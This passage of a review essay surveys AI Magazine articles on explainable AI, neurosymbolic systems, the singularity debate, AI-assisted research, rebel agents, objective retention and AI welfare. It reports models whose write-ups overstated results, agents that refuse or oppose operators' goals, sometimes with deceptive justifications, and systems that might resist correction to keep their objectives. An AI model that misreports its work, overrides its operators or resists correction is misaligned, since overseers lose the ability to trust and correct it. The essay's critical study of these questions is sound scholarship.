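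*XAI is in trouble* (Weber, Johs and colleagues, 2024), a cover article published five years after Gunning and Aha's, is much less hopeful. It describes four problems: researchers disagree about what the field covers, they lack shared, precise definitions, their reasons for doing the research are often questionable, and their evaluations are limited and inconsistent. Weber and colleagues suspect that AI researchers have borrowed carelessly from other disciplines or haven't been rigorous enough, and they recommend precautions against both.

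The vagueness matters in practice because a developer looking for a bug, a patient deciding whether to accept a diagnosis and a regulator checking for discrimination need different things, and a method that works for one may be useless to another. Some methods also have technical faults. Wilming, Clark and colleagues (2024) argue that explainable AI is unfit for quality control in machine learning, because popular methods can mark inputs as important even when they have nothing to do with what the model is supposed to predict.

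### When explanations help people decide

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which the magazine printed in 2024, examines whether explanations help people decide when to take an AI's advice. Its standard is "complementary performance", meaning that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Fok and Weld collected 29 results from 25 papers, on tasks such as predicting reoffending, treating sepsis and spotting fake reviews. Explanations clearly produced complementary performance in five of the results and failed to in 21. In the other three, the team beat both the person and the AI, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

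In all five, the explanation let people check the answer. Suppose an AI claims that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. SATzilla benefits similarly, since checking a solution is much easier than finding one. A quotation from a reliable source also lets people check the answer to a factual question, such as where Einstein was born.

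Most explanations don't make an AI's answer easier to check. If an AI wrongly rates a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it, those phrases may well be positive, but a person still has to read the whole review to find out that the writer hated the film. Explanations can even do harm. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which people trusted an AI more because it explained its answer, even when the answer was wrong. This extra trust can raise the joint score of a person and an AI if the AI is better than the person, but then the person contributes very little.

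Answers that people can check are valuable even when they come from a poor AI system. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels images correctly only 10 per cent of the time, and a person who does so 80 per cent of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, together they will be right 82 per cent of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82). This assumes that checking never fails, and it ignores the time spent checking the AI's wrong answers.

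The match between checking and success is a little too neat, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations let people check an answer, and the results of the studies were already available. They do offer a testable prediction. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits from a maze, showing the path to one exit should not help, but showing the shortest path to each of the three should. Their account still best explains why so many of the experiments failed. It also suggests that no explanation can help people with many important tasks, such as predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend next year, because nobody can check the answer when the prediction is made.

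### The case for keeping explanation

Defenders of explainable AI concede much of this. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto for the field, accepts that explanations can fail or mislead, and suggests leaving them out where they do harm, as they may in radiology. It also proposes showing people explanations for opposing conclusions, so that they have to make up their own minds. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, argue that researchers should stop expecting to open the black box of a large language model and consider what its users need. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, admit that explanations rarely affect real work, but want better foundations for the research.

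Fok and Weld think explanations may be more useful for debugging, audits and scientific discovery than for individual decisions. For example, an explanation could show developers that a lung cancer model bases its diagnosis on a mark outside the lung. These uses are a good reason to continue the research, but they differ from DARPA's original purpose.

Afroogh and colleagues go further, proposing to earn users' trust by having experts test and certify a system's performance instead of relying on post-hoc explanations. Their argument depends partly on defining such explanations as unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They say that if an explanation matched the original model completely, the model would already be interpretable and would need no explanation. Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters less than whether someone can check the answer. Their evidence is more persuasive because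 it comes from watching people make decisions.

### Gaur and Sheth on neurosymbolic systems

*Building Trustworthy NeuroSymbolic AI Systems* (Gaur and Sheth, 2023), which the magazine printed in 2024, proposes building consistency and explanation into AI systems from the start. Its approach, neurosymbolic AI, combines neural networks with explicit knowledge such as rules, databases of facts and medical guidelines. The paper's framework is called CREST, for consistency, reliability, explainability and safety, which together are supposed to produce trust. Several language models work together, and an evaluator rewards them for answers that fit expert knowledge. In mental health, for example, the evaluator could use the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire for depression, so that the system asks the questions a clinician would ask.

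To show why this is necessary, Gaur and Sheth tested how rewording a question affects the answers of an ordinary language model, GPT-3.5. They entered a question from a man who feared that his panic attacks made him a bad boyfriend, and the answer was reassuring. When they rephrased the question, the answer was that he was a bad partner. This kind of answer came up in 6 of 20 runs. From that they estimate that 9 million people could receive harmful responses if 100 million used such a model and 30 per cent of them asked moral questions. Twenty runs on one question cannot support that estimate. Even for that question, the true rate could be from about 12 to 54 per cent.

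Another, much larger test covered seven models and used 20,000 examples from a collection of moral questions, each rephrased up to a thousand times. Each model had to state the rule it had learned from the instructions, and its answer was then compared with the real rule. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude did better than open models such as Llama 2 and Falcon, but no model scored above 0.5 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. All of these models are now several generations old.

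Some of the inconsistency in their examples may come from the rewording. They treat "Should girls be given the car?" and "Should girls be allowed to drive the car?" as the same question, though the first could be about a gift. In another example, a model changes its judgement of a sad message from negative to positive after a few substitutions, but some of these, such as "sarcastic" for "funny" and "youngsters" for "childish", change the meaning.

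The large test also measures the problem only in ordinary models, so it doesn't show whether CREST would solve it. Gaur and Sheth illustrate the solution with examples from mental health, including a small model that asks safer and more relevant questions when guided by the PHQ-9 questionnaire. A clinician could compare the model's questions with the questionnaire, so this kind of explanation allows some checking. But Gaur and Sheth also hope that good explanations will reduce the need for people to oversee and verify a system's output, which seems misguided given Fok and Weld's results.

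A year after the magazine printed the article, there was still little evidence for the wider claim that neurosymbolic systems are trustworthy. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) notes a "plethora of claims" that they are, but no full empirical study. It also cites earlier work in which such systems routinely found shortcuts in their reasoning, so adding symbols to a neural network does not ensure that the network uses them as its designers intended.

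## Articles on self-improving AI, machine objectives and AI welfare

The issue that carried Dietterich's address also had a five-page article by Toby Walsh, who co-wrote the guide to teaching ethics. While Dietterich worried about cars and weapons already in development, Walsh (2017), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, considered the more distant prospect of a machine that improves itself so fast that it far surpasses human intelligence. He had presented the paper at AAAI's 2016 ethics workshop and changed very little before the magazine printed it.

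### Walsh's six arguments and Yampolskiy's replies

Walsh describes the singularity as the point at which people build a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself, after which its intelligence grows exponentially and soon exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He calls this runaway growth improbable but not impossible. He still expected machines to overtake people and, like many of his colleagues, thought superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away.

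In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replied to all six of Walsh's arguments and thanked Walsh for encouraging the reply. Their views were closer than the papers' titles suggest. Yampolskiy had published nearly the same objections in 2015, but he thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did.

Walsh uses the "fast thinking dog" to answer people who expect faster chips to bring about the singularity. He argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, because intelligence also depends on things like training and experience. Yampolskiy suggests that a dog with thousands of years to practise might learn to play decently, but nobody can test this. His comparison with computers is better. An Intel 286 processor is too slow to recognise live speech, but a fast enough processor can do it. So speed produces some new abilities, though this example doesn't show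 that it produces all of them.

The anthropocentric argument is that human intelligence is nothing special, so there is no reason to expect runaway growth once a machine passes it. Walsh also asks whether the machine would have to beat the average human or the smartest ever. Yampolskiy replies that the human level is special because of the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a universal computer can. But ordinary laptops are also universal computers, apart from their finite memory, and they do not redesign themselves.

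Walsh considers the "metaintelligence" argument one of the strongest. It holds that being good at a task is different from being good at improving how one learns tasks. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this did not improve deep learning itself, and people had to work out every advance in the algorithms. Yampolskiy answers that a machine superior to people in every domain would also be superior at AI research. He admits that nobody knows whether intelligence can be improved in this way, and he thinks the argument is probably the best of the six objections.

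Walsh's diminishing returns argument is that early improvements are easy and later ones harder, so a machine could keep improving itself forever and still not get very far.

The fifth argument concerns limits on intelligence. Some are physical, such as the speed of light. Others may emerge from complexity, as with Dunbar's number, the 100 to 250 stable relationships a person can maintain. Walsh sees little reason to assume such limits lie far above human intelligence. Yampolskiy thinks they may be so far away that nobody would notice them during an intelligence explosion. Neither has evidence about where the limits are, so this argument provides little evidence for or against a singularity.

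Walsh argues from computational complexity that some problems are too hard for any machine, however fast it improves. Yampolskiy accepts that such problems exist but points out that a machine doesn't have to solve them to count as superintelligent. He is right, since people can't solve them either.

### Diminishing returns and the evidence from 2026

Walsh illustrates diminishing returns with a machine whose every improvement is half as large as the last. If it starts at 1 and first gains a half, its intelligence is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds 2. Yampolskiy counters with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, in which the gains also shrink but the total grows without limit. However, this series needs 12,367 terms to pass 10, so a machine that improved on this schedule would never stop improving, but its growth would be too slow to call an explosion. Yampolskiy's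 more serious reply is that a machine that gets better at research may make bigger discoveries each time, so the returns need not diminish at all.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. The doubling in OpenAI's completion rate over seven months doesn't look like diminishing returns, but research as a whole may speed up by much less if the tasks agents can't finish delay the rest.

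METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has tried to estimate the overall effect at Anthropic, which commissioned the work. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR found Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of METR acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder in general.

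Even if METR is right, one doubling of the pace is compatible with both Walsh's view and Yampolskiy's. Runaway self-improvement requires each improvement in AI to lead to another at least as large, without needing ever more chips and staff. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. His calculation rests on many assumptions, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, likewise accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but does not expect a fast takeoff.

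*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that bears more directly on metaintelligence. The research group Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after experiments that cost thousands of dollars, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' write-ups overstated the results. The test covered only one method and a few models, and newer models did better, though they had already been exposed to the method.

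In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues found that agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, benchmarks suggest faster progress, probably because they consist of narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

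Walsh's article has therefore held up only in part. He thought that people might have to program superhuman machines "painfully", but Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged. His distinction between doing a task and improving how one learns is still useful, because agents are much better at running experiments than at inventing new training methods. There has been no runaway self-improvement so far, but this does not yet test his argument, which was about machines that can redesign themselves, and current machines cannot do so on their own.

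### Complexity after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Walsh's complexity argument starts with undecidable problems, which no AI system can fully solve, however fast it is, because no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. He adds that exponential growth in speed is not enough for superexponential algorithms. If an algorithm needs 2^(n²) steps for a problem of size n, a computer's speed has to double 21 times (121 − 100) to solve a problem of size 11 in the time it took to solve one of size 10, and another 23 times for size 12. Walsh knows that these are worst cases and that AI usually relies on heuristics, shortcuts that often work in practice. But he says that heuristics have fundamental limits too, and that a superhuman intelligence could not solve some classes of problem well, "even approximately".

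In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the best-known assumptions about hard problems. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time in the worst case. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), one of the company's internal models also found the core of a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT without human input.

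Walsh did not assume this hypothesis, so his two main examples are unaffected. But the refutation changes how much a faster computer can do. If an algorithm takes exponential time, each doubling of speed adds only a fixed number of variables to the largest 3-SAT problem a computer can solve in a day. With the new algorithms, the number of variables it can handle eventually outgrows any such fixed rate. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis and are now unsupported.

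Nobody has yet proved whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. *Quanta Magazine* still described the question as unsettled on 3 December 2026, in *Dual proofs of the longstanding "VP versus VNP" conjecture*. An algorithm can run faster than exponential time and still be far too slow for large problems. If P and NP are different, 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, and many of the standard results on problems that are hard even to approximate still hold. Walsh's claim about heuristics depends more on whether P equals NP than on the hypothesis that was disproved.

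The refutation is a bigger problem for a claim that Yampolskiy made in 2015 and quoted in his reply. He wrote that, assuming classes such as P and NP are separate, some problems would only ever have approximate solutions, and any improvement would come from more hardware, "not higher intelligence". For 3-SAT, the improvement came from a better algorithm that an AI found.

### Rebel agents

Agents that do research with little supervision will sometimes receive instructions that they should not follow. In *AI Rebel Agents*, Coman and Aha (2018) define rebel agents as ones that can oppose the goals or plans assigned to them, or the general attitudes or behaviour of others. They argue that, despite the robot uprisings of science fiction, the ability to say no has many possible benefits, including serving ethics and safety, helping an agent carry out its task correctly, and bringing a different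 point of view into a team.

*The AI Rebellion* (Aha and Coman, 2017), an earlier conference paper by the same two researchers, explains the idea through a character called Cara. In one scene, she is an engineer who refuses to continue with a project unless her supervisor delays the release, because a flaw could endanger users. In another, she turns down a task that would put too much strain on her colleagues. Aha and Coman then ask why the same behaviour should be unwelcome if Cara is a machine. They note that the rebel and the person giving the orders usually have different information. This is a good reason to allow refusals, since a robot may have seen something its operator hasn't.

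By 2017, one research group had built a hand-held tool that resists movements that would violate the task's specification, and another had designed a process by which a robot rejects unsafe or unethical commands. Aha and Coman distinguish such "non-compliance" from rebellion that the agent starts itself, for example by objecting to what a person is doing. They leave open what should cause a refusal. It could be a threshold (they give a line of code that triggers rebellion when "discontent" exceeds 5) or a prediction of what would happen if the agent obeyed.

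Dietterich's passenger who wants to reach the airport as soon as possible would be better off with a car of this kind. A car can refuse to run over pedestrians and still let its owner switch it off, so a rebel agent of this sort is compatible with the corrigible systems that Russell and colleagues wanted. Broader forms of rebellion conflict with corrigibility. Aha and Coman's list of motives includes self-actualisation, as when an agent objects to a task that would teach it nothing. In the magazine, Coman and Aha also discuss "counternarrative intelligence", the ability to produce alternative narratives that justify a rebellion, "either sincerely or deceptively". They acknowledge that rebel agents may pose risks. An agent that lies about its reasons would undo much of the benefit, because its operators could no longer tell a justified refusal from a malfunction.

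Later work has mostly kept to the narrower idea. The magazine returned to the subject in June 2025 with *Artificial intelligent disobedience*, which describes what disobedience might look like at each level of an agent's autonomy and proposes some initial boundaries for research. The agent it describes has standing goals as well as its handler's current command, anticipates what the handler will do, and deliberates if it finds a conflict. *R-HTN* (2026) compares its planning agents to guide dogs, which refuse to walk on at a busy junction even when told to. The agents have built-in directives, and when a command would violate one, they look for another way to do what the user wanted.

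Built-in directives work best if everyone agrees on what they should be. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rescue robot that encounters other victims on its way to the one it was sent to save. Moral frameworks may differ on whether it should stop. A utilitarian robot would presumably stop whenever that saved more lives, while one that put its duty first might carry on. Burton and colleagues wanted students to see how ethical theories diverge, and a programmer building this robot would have to choose between them.

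### Fasoro on keeping an objective

Fasoro's *Engineering AI for provable retention of objectives over time*, the magazine's only 2024 article on alignment, examines systems that start out aligned with human values but drift away from them as they learn and act on their own. Fasoro thinks research has concentrated on aligning systems at one moment and has neglected how to keep them aligned. The risk is greatest with self-rewriting systems of the kind Walsh discussed, because they might also rewrite their goals.

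Fasoro combines technical and ethical ideas in a conceptual framework based on philosophy and control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on course. The "provable" in the title is an aim. He presents no theorem in his summary of the work, and he lists the lack of a formal account of how objectives change as one obstacle to a proof. He wants researchers to prioritize adjusting systems' capabilities, involving more people in their design, and modelling them better so that people can verify that the systems stay aligned.

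Proving that a system will keep its objective would be of little use if the objective were wrong, as the vacuum cleaner's was. It could even do harm, because a system built to preserve its objective might resist people who try to correct it. Fasoro's goal is alignment with human values over time, which is better than preserving a fixed instruction because the system could change its objective when people found a mistake in it. But this alignment is harder to prove, because the proof would need a formal description of what people value.

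### The dispute over AI welfare

Burton and colleagues were unsure in 2017 whether people owe AI systems any care for the systems' own sake. Dorsch, Goddu and colleagues (2025) are much more certain in *Against AI welfare*, a comment the magazine printed that autumn. They criticise what they call a growing "AI welfare" movement.

Dorsch and colleagues argue that society needs a way to decide who is entitled to care. They want the test to rest on features that people can identify empirically, which they say counts against approaches that emphasise a potential for suffering. They offer a "Precarity Guideline" as such a test and conclude that living beings come before machine learning algorithms. They see the severity of humanitarian crises, climate change and biodiversity loss as a further reason for this priority.

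*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Long, Sebo and colleagues, did more than any other report to put AI welfare on companies' agendas. They argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or "robustly agentic", meaning roughly that the systems set and pursue goals in a sophisticated way. Either property might be enough for a system to matter morally. They do not claim that any current system is conscious, but they argue that the uncertainty is already large enough for companies to acknowledge the issue, look for evidence in their systems and prepare policies.

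The main disagreement is about the second step. Suffering is hard to detect in a machine, so a test based on observable features would be easier to apply, but it could pick out the wrong things. If a machine could suffer without being precarious, the guideline would not cover it. If a bacterium counts as precarious, Dorsch and colleagues would have to explain why it deserves more care than a machine that might have feelings.

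The step about crises is more persuasive, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that living beings have priority when care for AI would use up money or attention they need. That would hold even if some AI systems had interests. The step doesn't show that AI systems deserve nothing, because some measures, such as letting a chatbot end an abusive conversation, would take very little away from famine relief.

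*Response to Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a forum post, rejects the idea that agency without experience could be enough for welfare. It argues that losing does not harm a chess engine that feels nothing, and it recommends thinking of AI systems as a special class of tools. This is a good objection to Long, Sebo and colleagues' argument from agency alone, but it doesn't answer their argument from consciousness. *AI welfare is Frankfurtian bullshit* (2026) summarises a position paper by Yunze Xiao, Gordon Dai and colleagues. They argue, without taking a position on whether AI welfare is possible, that current methods of assessing it fail for structural reasons that don't affect other kinds of AI evaluation. If they are right, companies that follow the advice to look for evidence may learn very little from it.

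In *The collective risk structure of AI welfare*, Dorsch suggests that artificial agents could come to represent themselves as having commitments by taking part in practices such as giving reasons and holding one another to account. Society would then have to balance the need to recognise such agents against the care it owes to vulnerable beings. Dorsch is more open here to the moral claims of machines than in the earlier *Against AI welfare*.
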